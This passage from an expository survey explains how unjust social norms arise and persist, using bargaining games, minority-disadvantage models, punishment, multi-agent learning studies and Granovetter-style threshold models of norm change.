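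But rarer errors, which make equity dominate in the long run, also make the wait longer. A given run of four mistakes has a probability of one in 810,000 when ε is 10%, and one in 8.1 billion when ε is 1%. A theorem that favours equity is little comfort if the unjust norm can outlast any society that follows it.

Actual unjust norms have often fallen sooner than the model's waiting times would suggest. Jim Crow lasted less than a century in a population of millions, where a chance run of independent mistakes would have taken far longer to end it. This suggests that such norms usually end through something other than random error, such as organised protest, new laws or changed payoffs. The waiting times are better evidence of how little random error does to end a norm than of how long a real norm will last.

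### Does discrimination emerge, or only persist?

Gérard Weisbuch, a physicist, rebuilt the model with a different kind of learner. In Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, agents do not remember what opponents did. Each keeps a score J for each demand and updates it after every game:

J ← (1 − γ)J + π.

Here π is what the demand has just earned, or zero for the two demands that the agent did not make, and γ is the rate at which old profits fade. The agent then chooses each demand with a probability proportional to exp(βJ). When β is high, she nearly always picks the demand with the best score, and when it is low, she picks almost at random. Mistakes therefore become rarer as the gap between the scores grows, whereas in the original model they are equally common no matter how clearly the agent's experience favours one demand.

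Weisbuch never found the fractious state in which agents waver between High and Low, even when he searched for it, and he suspects it was a product of the constant error rate. His populations could still divide into agents who always demanded High and agents who always demanded Low. Two tagged groups never arrived at a discriminatory norm from random, unbiased starts. They reached it only if they already leaned that way, for example because one group began with a stronger preference for High. Once there, they stayed, and he describes the norm as an attractor of the learning process rather than a long but temporary phase. He interprets this to mean that learning preserves and strengthens discrimination that began in some other way, such as through wars and invasions.

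This disagreement is much more about how unjust norms arise than about why they last. It also depends partly on what counts as an unbiased start. Weisbuch means that both groups draw their initial preferences from the same balanced range. The models that O'Connor surveys also start at random, but in many of them the two groups happen to begin with quite different mixtures of demands, which is the kind of initial bias that Weisbuch requires. Small accidental differences might matter in small populations but become negligible in large ones. In either case, a society with a history of conquest does not have a balanced start, so Weisbuch's result offers little reassurance about such societies.

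In his later lattice model, where agents bargain with their neighbours, learners also deviate at different rates. An agent who always gets 7 tries something else less than once in a million games, while one who always gets 3 does so about twice in a thousand. People with little to lose experiment more, but the original model leaves this out by giving everyone the same error rate.

### When inequality wins even in the long run

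Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) conclude in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that unequal experimentation helps the disadvantaged less than one might expect. They study a "contract game" in which a poor agent and a rich agent both get nothing unless they name the same contract. The unequal contract gives the poor agent less than the rich one, and the equal contract gives both the same. One of their illustrations is bus seating under Jim Crow, where the unequal convention put Black passengers at the back and the equal one would have been first come, first served.

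The unequal contract gives the rich 7 and the poor 3, while the equal one gives each side 5. The thresholds differ from those of the demand game because every mismatch now gives both sides nothing. A rich agent gives up the unequal contract once more than 7/12 of the poor (58%) reject it, and a poor agent does so once more than 3/8 of the rich (37.5%) reject it. If everyone errs at random and at the same rate, the unequal contract is therefore most easily overturned when enough rich people offer equal terms by mistake. Hwang and colleagues consider this historically absurd, since the people who challenge unequal conventions are mostly those who suffer under them.

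They therefore allow deviation to be intentional to some degree. An agent deviates towards the contract her own group prefers with probability ε, and towards the other contract with the much smaller probability ε^ι, where ι measures how intentional deviation is. In support, they cite a coordination experiment in which players departed from their best reply 2.25% of the time when that reply was also their preferred option, and 20.85% of the time when it was not.

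In the extreme case, only the poor rebel against the unequal convention and only the rich rebel against the equal one. With 100 rich agents and 100 poor ones, it takes 59 poor rebels to end the unequal convention and 63 rich rebels to end the equal one, so equality is slightly favoured in the long run. With 200 poor agents and 100 rich ones, it takes 117 poor rebels to end the unequal convention but still only 63 rich rebels to restore it, so the unequal convention is now favoured in the long run, or "stochastically stable". With these payoffs, this happens once the poor outnumber the rich by a little over 7%.

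Being numerous hurts the poor because each act of defiance in the model is rare and independent of the others. A larger group needs more of these acts to coincide to reach the same share, which is less likely, just as 580 heads in 1,000 coin tosses are less likely than 58 in 100. Hwang and colleagues prove more generally that an unequal convention can be stochastically stable even if it produces less in total than the equal one, provided that deviation is intentional enough and the poor are sufficiently numerous. Unequal conventions can also last when the poor mostly deal with people nearby and the elite has wider contacts.

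This result depends mostly on the assumption that people deviate independently. People who organise a boycott coordinate their defiance, and large numbers then become an advantage. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that rebellion is probably correlated in reality and present the model as a benchmark without coordination. They also leave out the possibility that one side risks more by defying the norm, as was plainly the case under Jim Crow. (Experiments on committed minorities, who keep to an alternative norm whatever others do, examine a different way for a small group to tip a population.) Still, the model undercuts the reassurance offered by the stochastic stability result, because whether equity wins in the very long run depends on who deviates and how, as well as on the payoffs.

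### Punishment can hold up almost anything

In all these models, norms last without anybody punishing anyone. Real communities often do punish, which allows a much wider range of behaviour to persist. Suppose that following a rule leaves a person worse off by c, and that her neighbours' punishment for breaking it leaves her worse off by p. She does better by complying whenever p is greater than c, whether or not the rule does anybody any good. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows more generally that punishment can sustain any behaviour, including behaviour that benefits nobody.

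Punishing rule-breakers takes time and makes enemies, so the argument is incomplete without an account of why people do it. Punishers benefit people who don't punish, so cooperators who leave the punishing to others do better than those who do it themselves (Henrich and Boyd 2001). One solution is to punish people who fail to punish. If being shunned for not joining in is worse than shunning a rule-breaker, everyone joins in. Punishers also give up very little when nearly everyone complies, because there is hardly anyone to punish, whereas cooperators give up the same amount no matter how many others cooperate. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues 2003) uses this asymmetry to explain how punishment can survive in large groups even though it disadvantages the punisher.

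A small penalty can reverse the long-run advantage of equity in the demand game. Suppose that yellows, the favoured group, shun any yellow who asks greens for only 5, and that this lowers her payoff by 1, a tenth of the resource. Asking for 5 now gives her 4, so she keeps demanding 7 until 7(1 − q) falls below 4, which happens when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Upsetting the equity norm takes only 40%, so the discriminatory norm is now the harder one to leave.

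Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people use punishment in this way. In an ordinary public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Contributions grow and benefit the group, though each player would earn more by holding back. Punishment usually helps the group by making people contribute. Abbink and colleagues changed the returns so that contributing harmed both the contributor and the group. Yet players contributed more when they could punish one another, which left the group poorer.

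In a second experiment, most participants judged *not* contributing to be socially inappropriate, whether or not punishment was available. Most likely, people brought a norm of contributing from situations where it helps and enforced it where it did harm. The experiment shows that people who can punish don't reliably punish the behaviour that hurts them, but it doesn't show a group inventing a bad norm. The norm also wasn't unjust in the sense of favouring one group over another.

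It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond the laboratory. *Human and nonhuman norms* notes considerable disagreement about how much people punish, and why, outside economic games and outside the Western societies that most experiments have sampled. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) says that rules about how to enforce norms also vary a lot between societies, and proposes that people learn these rules by watching others punish. If so, newcomers to a community could learn whom to shun without learning why.

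### Norms that people privately reject

Enforcement can also mislead the people who take part in it. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a norm but think that others accept it. The landlords surveyed in 1972, for example, underestimated one another's tolerance. If a landlord turned away an unmarried couple for fear of what his colleagues would think, he would have given those colleagues one more reason to believe that landlords disapprove. Private opinion could then change completely without any visible change in behaviour.

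People often follow norms that they do not endorse, as *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out, and some of them also help to enforce those norms. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* distinguishes sincere punishment from hypocritical punishment, in which people penalise others for breaking a rule that they do not themselves keep or favour. A bystander cannot easily tell the two apart, because someone who scolds a neighbour to avoid suspicion looks just like someone who means it. The judgements in Abbink and colleagues' second experiment are similarly ambiguous, because a person who calls an act socially inappropriate may be reporting what others frown on.

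A norm that rests on pluralistic ignorance can survive even when nobody supports it, but it depends on a mistaken belief about what others think, so publishing an honest survey might be enough to end it. The discriminatory norm in the demand game doesn't depend on a mistake, because greens correctly believe that yellows will demand 7. Announcing that every green hates the arrangement would change nothing unless it also led yellows to expect different demands. People who want to end an unjust norm therefore need to know which kind they face, since correcting beliefs about what others think works only when those beliefs are false.

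### Pointless taboos in artificial agents

Using a berry-gathering simulation of the kind Sontuoso describes, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that artificial agents learned to punish and comply faster and more steadily when they had an additional "silly rule" against a harmless berry. The gain appeared in the middle stages of learning. In a summary of the later version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) attributed the benefit to the extra practice.

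The researchers, however, chose which berries were forbidden, and the agents learned only to enforce the ban. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studied agents whose norms were not chosen for them. These agents could all see who had punished whom, learned to predict what the group would disapprove of, and had a built-in motive to punish accordingly. Patterns of punishment that arose by chance early in learning then grew, because each agent joined in punishing whatever others already seemed to punish. In two collective tasks this "bandwagon" effect helped the agents to cooperate, though the form of cooperation they settled on was partly arbitrary.

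Agents can acquire pointless rules without any punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume the others share a set of norms and try to infer those norms from the others' behavior. The agents lived in a simulated world with apples to eat and a river to clean, and considered 68 possible norms. When three agents started with no norms, they came to agree on some within 300 steps, and many of these norms served no function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that the cause was the agents' built-in reluctance to break any rule they believed in, which can sustain useless or even harmful norms.

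Another of their experiments shows where a pointless rule might come from. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them, but only about a third of the norms it came to believe in were among the five. Some of the others were overlapping versions of real ones. But the newcomer also concluded, wrongly, that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. The newcomer therefore never saw anyone move under those conditions and inferred that moving was forbidden.

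Prohibitions were also easier to pass on than duties. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced agents one at a time with newcomers, the ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties tied to particular roles, such as cleaning the river, died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Newcomers could see everyone obeying the ban all the time, but a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. The norms that survived in this population were the ones newcomers could easily observe, and the useful duty was lost.

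More recent theory clarifies which norms need such support. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, treats a norm as a prescription for one's own behaviour paired with a description of how the other person will behave. Building on earlier work by Morsky and Akçay, he explains that a norm can resist rivals only if following the prescription is the best reply to the behaviour described. Traffic lights can meet this condition, because a driver is better off stopping at red when the cross traffic has green and will go. A ban on eating harmless berries meets it only if others punish eating them or the agent minds breaking rules, because otherwise the agent just goes without food. The 7–3 norm between yellows and greens meets it even without punishment or a dislike of breaking rules.

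## How a population's make-up affects which norm it learns

In the models of greens and yellows, both groups were the same size, and chance decided which ended up with 7. Real groups usually differ in size and wealth, and their members disagree about what is right. Such differences can make one norm more likely than another, though not always in the same direction. Much depends on whether agents can recognise a difference and treat one another accordingly, as they can with a tag but usually can't with a private moral conviction.

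### How a minority can learn to ask for less

Suppose a large population is 10% greens and 90% yellows, and everyone meets at random. Greens then meet yellows in 90% of their encounters, whereas yellows meet greens in only 10% of theirs. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2019) showed that this difference in numbers can be enough to produce a norm that disadvantages the minority, without prejudice or any difference in ability. He called this the cultural Red King effect.

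According to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, species that evolve quickly have an advantage because they can keep ahead of predators and parasites. Bergstrom and Lachmann found in 2003 that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly sometimes gets more of the benefit, and they named this the Red King effect. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) explains the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer change course, so the other driver has to.

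O'Connor simulated the effect with the best-reply learners that Axtell and colleagues used. Suppose each learner remembers the last ten demands from the other group and can demand 4, 5 or 6. At the start nobody has any memories, so everyone demands at random. A green collects ten memories of yellows in about 11 encounters, while a yellow needs about 100 encounters to collect ten memories of greens. The yellows a green meets early on have therefore learned very little about greens, and their demands are still close to random. Against such opponents, demanding 4 always earns 4, demanding 5 succeeds two times in three and averages 3.3, and demanding 6 succeeds one time in three and averages 2. Greens therefore learn to demand 4. By the time most yellows have much experience of greens, greens are already demanding 4, and the best reply to that is 6.

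Making meetings between the groups rarer would not remove this asymmetry. Each such meeting involves one green and one yellow, so if yellows outnumber greens nine to one, the average green has nine times as many of these meetings as the average yellow. O'Connor reports a similar pattern in work with Hannah Rubin, in which agents bargain only with those they are linked to in a network. Minority members have more links to the other group on average, because those links are divided among fewer agents, and they more often end up with the low demand.

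In Bruner's own model, agents have no memories but copy successful members of their own group. A green's success depends mostly on how she deals with yellows, so a demand that works against yellows spreads quickly among greens. A yellow's success hardly depends on greens, so yellows are slow to adopt whatever works against greens. O'Connor explains that the effect disappears in a standard large-population model where agents switch to the best reply at a fixed rate, because the two groups then adapt equally fast. Being outnumbered therefore matters only if experience or payoffs determine how fast agents learn.

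### When the minority comes out ahead

Fast learning is a disadvantage only when the first thing to learn is to ask for little. If the demands are 2, 5 and 8 instead, Low earns 2 against an opponent who demands at random and High averages 2.7. A fast learner is now more likely to move towards the high demand, and the slower group then adjusts to her. The two demands are equally good when the low demand L satisfies

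L = (10 − L)/3, that is, when L = 2.5.

The table compares this calculation with the outcomes of O'Connor's simulations, in which a larger majority shifted the odds towards one group or the other.

| Demands | Low earns | Medium averages | High averages | Group favoured in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Majority |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | Majority |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
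| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority |
| 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 3.3 | 3 | Minority |

The switch occurs between L = 2 and L = 3, which matches the calculation. O'Connor gives the same boundary for earlier models in which the two populations evolve by copying success. In those models, the fast learners do better if L is below 3.

The two effects differ in strength. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, equal division was always the most likely outcome, and being a minority helped only slightly. With demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, a large enough majority was nearly certain to get the bigger share, but that split, 5.5 to 4.5, is the mildest inequality in the table. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, a majority making up 90% of the population got 7 in only about a fifth of the runs. Group size alone therefore explains a small disadvantage much better than a large one.

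It can explain more when combined with other features of real bargaining. O'Connor first made the agents risk-averse, so that each extra unit of the resource mattered less to them than the one before. This makes a small but certain share more attractive. Under her formula for how much agents value a share, Low is worth 3.3 against a random opponent and High only 2.2, even when the demands are 2, 5 and 8. The advantage in her simulations therefore passed from the minority to the majority. Likewise, when agents could demand any whole number from 1 to 9, the minority had a slight advantage without risk aversion, but the majority did better with it. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets tend to be more risk-averse, so a minority that is already poor should suffer more from the effect than a rich one.

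She then had some agents demand High the first time they met a member of the other group, as mildly suspicious people might, but otherwise respond to experience as before. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a 90% majority, increasing this suspicion raised the majority's chance of ending up with 7 from about 20% to about 85%. Both groups were equally suspicious, but the minority met the other group's high demands more often and gave way sooner. Existing discrimination had a similar effect. If some majority members arrived expecting more and some minority members expecting less, the minority adapted quickly to those expectations, whereas slower learners might have held out until the majority changed. O'Connor's example is a profession that one group has traditionally dominated, such as law when women began to enter it. The first women were a tiny minority, and everyone brought the norms of the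 wider society with them.

The same reasoning applies to hawk-dove. O'Connor's survey mentions work by Hoffmann and by Amadae and Watts in which tagged groups played that game and one group ended up always yielding to the other. With the payoffs used earlier, a hawk averages 0 and a dove 0.5 against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, so the minority, which learns faster, should become the doves. If each hawk lost less than 1 in a fight, rather than 2, playing hawk would have the higher average payoff, and learning faster would help the minority. A minority is therefore more likely to be disadvantaged when fights do more damage.

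Being in the minority is also only one of several things that can make a group learn quickly. O'Connor points to earlier work by Young in which groups had access to different amounts of information about past bargains. Agents who know of many past bargains change their demands less readily than agents who remember only a few. For instance, landlords who share records of past rents may hold out longer than tenants who know only their own, even if there are more tenants than landlords.

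### An experiment on minority status

Simulated agents start with random demands, but people usually don't. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, therefore tested whether group size matters among human bargainers. In 14 trials with 112 people in total, they divided participants into groups and had them play a bargaining game repeatedly. Minority group members ended up with fewer resources than majority group members, a statistically significant difference.

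Statistical significance means that chance alone would seldom produce such a difference, not that the difference was large. People in the same trial respond to one another, so the sample is effectively 14 groups of eight rather than 112 independent bargainers. We can also learn little from eight people in a laboratory about how fast the effect would develop in a city, where members of a majority may go for weeks without dealing with a particular minority.

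People can earn less because they have learned to ask for less or because more of their bargains fail, and only the first is the Red King effect. Mohseni and colleagues conclude only that their results, together with the earlier theory, give some reason to think that the effect may occur in real groups. The experiment does make it harder to dismiss the effect as a product of the simulations' random starting points.

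### Unequal power

Two groups of equal size may still differ in what happens to their members when a bargain fails. Someone with savings can turn down a bad job offer more easily than someone with rent to pay. In the demand game, modellers represent this with the disagreement point, the payoff an agent receives if the two demands are incompatible. So far, this payoff has been 0 for everyone.

A higher disagreement point helps even in classical bargaining theory. John Nash's solution is the division that maximises

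(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two payoffs and d₁ and d₂ the two disagreement points. If both disagreement points are 0, a resource of 10 divides into 5 and 5. If one agent can fall back on 2, the division becomes 6 and 4 in her favour, although the failed bargain never happens.

Among agents who learn, a good fallback works by making high demands less risky. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a disagreement point of 0, High is the worst choice against a random opponent. If the agent instead gets 2 when a bargain fails, High averages 3.7, Medium 4 and Low 3. Medium is still the best choice, but a small shift in what she remembers is now enough to make her demand 7. If a third of her opponents demand High, she switches from Medium to High once 40% of all her opponents demand Low, compared with 48% without the fallback.

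Not everyone in a powerful group is powerful, however. LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, simulated two tagged groups of equal size in which only some members had a better fallback. Even one powerful member made her whole group more likely to end up with the larger share. Her fallback makes high demands less risky, so she makes them, and members of the other group who meet her learn to expect high demands from people with her tag. They begin to ask such people for less, and the rest of her group learn that they can ask for more, without anyone making threats.

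Individually powerful people can also lose out because of their group. LaCroix and O'Connor observed runs in which agents with the better fallback received less than their opponents, because a norm against their tag had already formed. They compare this with the division of housework. Economists have explained women's larger share by what each partner could expect after a divorce, which is often worse for the woman. If that is right, couples with equal prospects should share the work equally. But women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of the housework. This is easier to understand if couples follow a norm for men and women in general instead of bargaining from scratch.

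A disagreement point captures only one kind of power. As LaCroix and O'Connor acknowledge, a powerful agent may also remove or worsen some of her opponent's options, or change what he believes about them. White authorities under Jim Crow did much more than rely on having a comfortable alternative if bargaining failed. The simulations are more relevant to the period after Jim Crow, since they suggest that a few very wealthy people could push a norm in their group's favour even if everybody else bargained on equal terms.

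### Tags that people can change or misread

Discriminatory norms need a tag that people cannot easily drop. O'Connor's survey lists, among the topics of this literature, O'Connor's question of which kinds of social category can support unfairness and which cannot. The payoffs of the demand game supply part of the answer. Suppose that yellows take 7 from greens, that both groups share equally among themselves, and that a fraction y of the population is yellow. The average payoffs are then

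Yellow: 5y + 7(1 − y) = 7 − 2y
Green: 3y + 5(1 − y) = 5 − 2y

so a green would gain 2 per encounter by becoming yellow, whatever the size of the groups. If changing is free, greens keep converting until none are left. Everyone then averages 5, because there is nobody left to take 7 from.

The norm survives if the burden of changing tags outweighs the gain. A person can learn a new accent more easily than she can acquire a new skin colour, and converting to another religion may be formally easy but mean losing her family. Yellows also have a reason to keep the tag hard to acquire, because their average payoff falls from 7 − 2y to 5 as greens join them. The end of discrimination can also bring losses. In the hawk-dove game with equal numbers of reds and blues, a red averages 4/3 and a blue 1/3. If all the blues turned red, everyone would average 2/3. The blues would be twice as well off, but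 the colour rule would no longer prevent fights, and the overall average would fall from 5/6 to 2/3.

Ambiguous tags weaken discrimination in another way, because agents who misread them make the wrong demand. Suppose the two groups are equally large and each agent misreads the other's tag with probability e, independently of what the other sees. A yellow who thinks she has met a green can get 7 only if her opponent really is green and has also recognised her as yellow, which has a probability of (1 − e)². If she asks for 5 instead, she fails only when her opponent is in fact a yellow who has mistaken her for a green, which has a probability of e². Asking for 7 is better as long as

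7(1 − e)² > 5(1 − e²), that is, as long as e < 1/6.

The discriminatory norm stops being an equilibrium when agents misread more than about 17% of tags. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. The milder norm is more fragile because taking 6 instead of 5 gains too little to make up for the extra failures. Broad categories such as gender and age are convenient for discrimination because strangers can usually recognise them at a glance.

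### Difference as an obstacle to cooperation

The demand game assumes that people are willing to deal with one another. An earlier paper, *Diversity, tolerance and the social contract* (Bruner, 2013), examines whether diversity stops cooperation from starting. It uses the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Players do best when both hunt stag, but one who hunts stag alone does worst. Hunting hare is safer because a player can catch one alone.

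In Bruner's model, each agent has a visible trait and a level of tolerance. She cooperates when her trait differs from the other agent's by less than her tolerance. Bruner found that if traits are fixed, as race is and religion often is, the population is unlikely to achieve general cooperation. Tolerance is hard to establish because it benefits an agent only when others are tolerant too. A tolerant agent who offers to hunt stag with an intolerant stranger gets nothing.

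If agents can change their traits, cooperation becomes possible, but at first only among agents who resemble one another, and diversity disappears. Over time, random changes introduce agents who are more tolerant of difference. These agents prosper, and diversity of traits returns. This is probably because tolerance has almost no disadvantage in a uniform population, where tolerant agents hardly ever meet anyone their less tolerant neighbours would refuse to cooperate with. By the time different agents appear, enough agents may be willing to cooperate with them.

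Changeable traits therefore let the disadvantaged escape in the demand game and let cooperation begin in the stag hunt. But in both cases people gain by becoming like those who would otherwise exploit or exclude them. In the stag hunt, diversity eventually returns. In the demand game, greens who have turned yellow have no incentive to turn back while the norm against greens is still in force, so equality may depend on everyone continuing to look the same. An outside critic could reasonably object to that condition, particularly if the trait were a religion or a language.

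### Agents with different moral outlooks

People can also differ in what they value. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, built populations of artificial agents with different moral rewards and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single game, a player therefore scores more points by defecting, whatever the other player does.

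Each population had 16 agents and ran for 30,000 episodes. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move and chose one of them as a partner. The two then decided whether to cooperate, each knowing only the other's last move. Small neural networks learned which partners and which moves brought the highest reward. Selfish agents received only their payoff from the game. Four other kinds of agent had prosocial rewards instead, and another four had the antisocial opposites.

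| Prosocial agent | What it receives reward for | Antisocial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A high total payoff for both players | Rewarded for a low total |
| Deontological | Nothing, but it loses 5 for defecting against a partner who last cooperated | Gains 5 for doing so |
| Equality | Equal payoffs | Rewarded for unequal payoffs |
| Kindness | Cooperating, whatever the partner does (5) | Rewarded for defecting |

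Tennant and colleagues compared nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where the largest group was utilitarian or kind. It was about 60% where the largest group was deontological, and lower where that group cared about equality. It was lowest where the largest group was anti-utilitarian, because mutual defection produces the smallest total payoff.

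Selfish agents learned to defect nearly all the time in most of these populations. A utilitarian majority made them more cooperative for a while, but by the second half of training they were cooperating only 10% of the time. Only an equality majority had a lasting effect, with selfish agents cooperating close to 40% of the time. The equality agents cooperated at about the same rate, and Tennant and colleagues think the selfish agents adapted to this. A plausible explanation is that an agent that wants equal payoffs tries to match what its partner does. Against a partner that matches, a selfish agent gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. But a kind partner cooperates anyway, so the selfish agent can defect against it and get 4.

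The most cooperative population was not the one that changed selfish agents the most. Equality agents valued mutual defection, where both players got 1, as highly as mutual cooperation, where both got 3, and they reached equal payoffs as often through defection as through cooperation.

The deontological agents were the easiest to exploit. They learned to cooperate almost always, but they preferred partners who had just defected. Their rule only penalised them for defecting against someone who had cooperated, so by choosing a defector they could be sure of not breaking it. Aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents took advantage of this and defected against them again and again. Deontological agents earned less in the game than any other type, even though their own moral reward was high in many populations, especially when they were the majority. Judged by the rule they had, they were doing well.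 (Kant, whom Tennant and colleagues cite as an inspiration for this type, would hardly recognise the rule as his own. It lacks any duty to resist wrongdoing or to protect others from it.)

Partner choice does not solve this problem by itself. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier work in which purely selfish agents learned to cooperate once they could choose partners, because everyone preferred to play with cooperators and a defector risked being left out. But in a morally mixed population, some agents prefer defectors, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. In the population with a selfish majority, the selfish agents defected often without becoming unpopular.

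The agents were very simple, and the researchers fixed each one's moral outlook in advance. The simulation therefore shows how a mixture of outlooks affects behaviour, but not which outlooks would survive if agents could change them. Prosocial agents generally earned less than selfish and antisocial ones. If agents had also copied the values of whoever earned most, prosocial agents would presumably have become rarer, even though a prosocial majority produced some of the best results for the population as a whole.

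### Rival standards of judgement

The standards by which people judge one another can also spread or die out. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, studied this with a gossip-group model like the one Sontuoso describes. Agents take turns as donors, who can help a recipient at a cost c, giving the recipient a larger benefit b. Donors help recipients in good standing and refuse those in bad standing. Members of a gossip group share one opinion of everyone, but another group may have a different opinion. All groups judge a donor good for helping someone in good standing and bad for refusing, but they can disagree about how to judge a donor who meets someone in bad standing.

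| Standard of assessment | Donor who helps someone bad | Donor who refuses someone bad |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good |

When two groups compete, agents tend to move to the group whose members earn more, and eventually one group takes over. If both use the same standard, the larger group nearly always wins, because its members agree with more of the people they meet and waste less help on people who won't help them. If the standards differ, a smaller group can win. Stern Judging could usually take over from a minority. When recipients gained ten times what helpers gave up, Stern Judging or Simple Standing could displace Shunning even if 80% of the population started out as shunners.

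Kessinger and colleagues derive a condition for when group 1 will grow from an equal split:

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

Here g₁₁ is the share of group 1 that group 1 itself regards as good, g₁₂ is the share of group 1 that group 2 regards as good, and so on. The condition compares how much the members of each group help one another and how much each group helps the other. Stern Judging and Simple Standing produce about as much help within a group, since members of each group regard 96% of their own group as good. But people who use Simple Standing regard 83% of the stern judges as good, whereas the stern judges regard only 75% of them as good. If helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 2, the left-hand side is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, so the group of stern judges grows.

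Stern Judging therefore wins this contest because its followers receive more help from outsiders than they give. It also produces a lot of cooperation once everyone has adopted it, and Kessinger and colleagues call it socially optimal. But this shared benefit does not explain why it spreads, since agents change groups for their own gain, whether or not the eventual outcome is good for everyone.

Stern Judging's victory also depends on shared gossip. When every agent judged others privately, Stern Judging did poorly and Simple Standing beat the other standards, because disagreement spreads quickly under Stern Judging. Suppose that one group thinks Bob is good and another thinks he is bad. The groups will disagree about Ann whether she helps Bob or refuses, because Stern Judging approves of helping good people and refusing bad ones, and disapproves of the opposite. Under Simple Standing, both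 groups approve of Ann if she helps Bob, so their disagreement about him doesn't spread to her. This is why, when two equally large groups both use Stern Judging, each regards about 97% of its own members as good but only 47% of the other group's, even though mistakes are rare.

The number of separate groups therefore matters even if everyone has the same moral standard. Under Stern Judging, Kessinger and colleagues found that cooperation fell from over 90% with one gossip group to about 70% with two, and further with three or more, until defectors could take over. Cooperation fell much less under Simple Standing. Each group in the model keeps its own records, never learns why another group disagrees, and takes the disagreement as evidence of bad character, so the groups don't pool their perspectives to reach a better judgement. A society whose groups shared their information and reasons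 might do better with several groups than this model suggests.

Cooperation recovers if people deal mostly with their own group, because they are then judged by people who share their opinions. In the model, agents who avoided outsiders could spread through a population whose members did not, unless dealings with outsiders were more rewarding. These agents did not favour their own group and would have helped any outsider in good standing. But agents must be able to recognise outsiders to avoid them, and a recognisable group membership can serve as a tag. A population that began with only separate opinions about who had behaved well could thus acquire the two visible groups that a discriminatory norm requires.

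## When diversity helps to overturn a norm and when it protects one

The thresholds for displacing a norm in the demand game, such as the 2/7 of greens who must ask for an equal share, rest on the assumption that all members of a group have the same payoffs and so switch at the same point. Real people differ in how much they dislike a norm and in how many others must break it before they will. These differences can overturn a norm that a more uniform population would keep, but they can also stop a change halfway.

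### Granovetter's hundred people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. His main example was a riot, but the model also fits the breaking of a norm. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks the norm first. The person with a threshold of 1 then breaks it because one person has, the person with a threshold of 2 breaks it because two have, and so on until all 100 have broken it.

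If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks the norm, but nobody is willing to be second, so the change stops there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

An observer would probably infer that the first crowd hated the norm and the second supported it, although 99 of the people are the same in both. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler) describes a similar difficulty in real societies, where it is hard to know whether a norm reflects people's current views or lags behind them.

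The example is fragile because every step depends on one person. In a large population, the outcome depends more on the overall spread of thresholds. Suppose thresholds, as percentages of the population, follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about 2% of people go first and the change stops at about 4%. If it is 13, the change reaches almost everyone, because the wider curve has slightly more people at the low end, where a change has to begin.

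A more diverse population also has more people with high thresholds. With a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, nearly a third of the population changes without waiting for anybody, but the change stops at about 90% because the rest would change only after almost everyone else had, or never. If everybody's threshold were exactly 25%, nobody would start, but an organised quarter of the population would bring everyone else along. Diverse thresholds therefore make it easier for a change to start by itself but harder for it to reach everyone.

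### A norm that has become harmful

Thresholds depend partly on what people want. Suppose that when two people who follow different practices meet, each loses k, and that the new practice is in itself worth v more to a person than the old one. If a share q of the population has already changed, the new practice gives her v − k(1 − q) on average and the old one gives her −kq. She changes when

q > ½(1 − v/k).

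Someone who doesn't care which practice prevails (v = 0) waits for half of the population to change first. If v is half of k, she waits for a quarter, and if v is greater than k, she changes alone.

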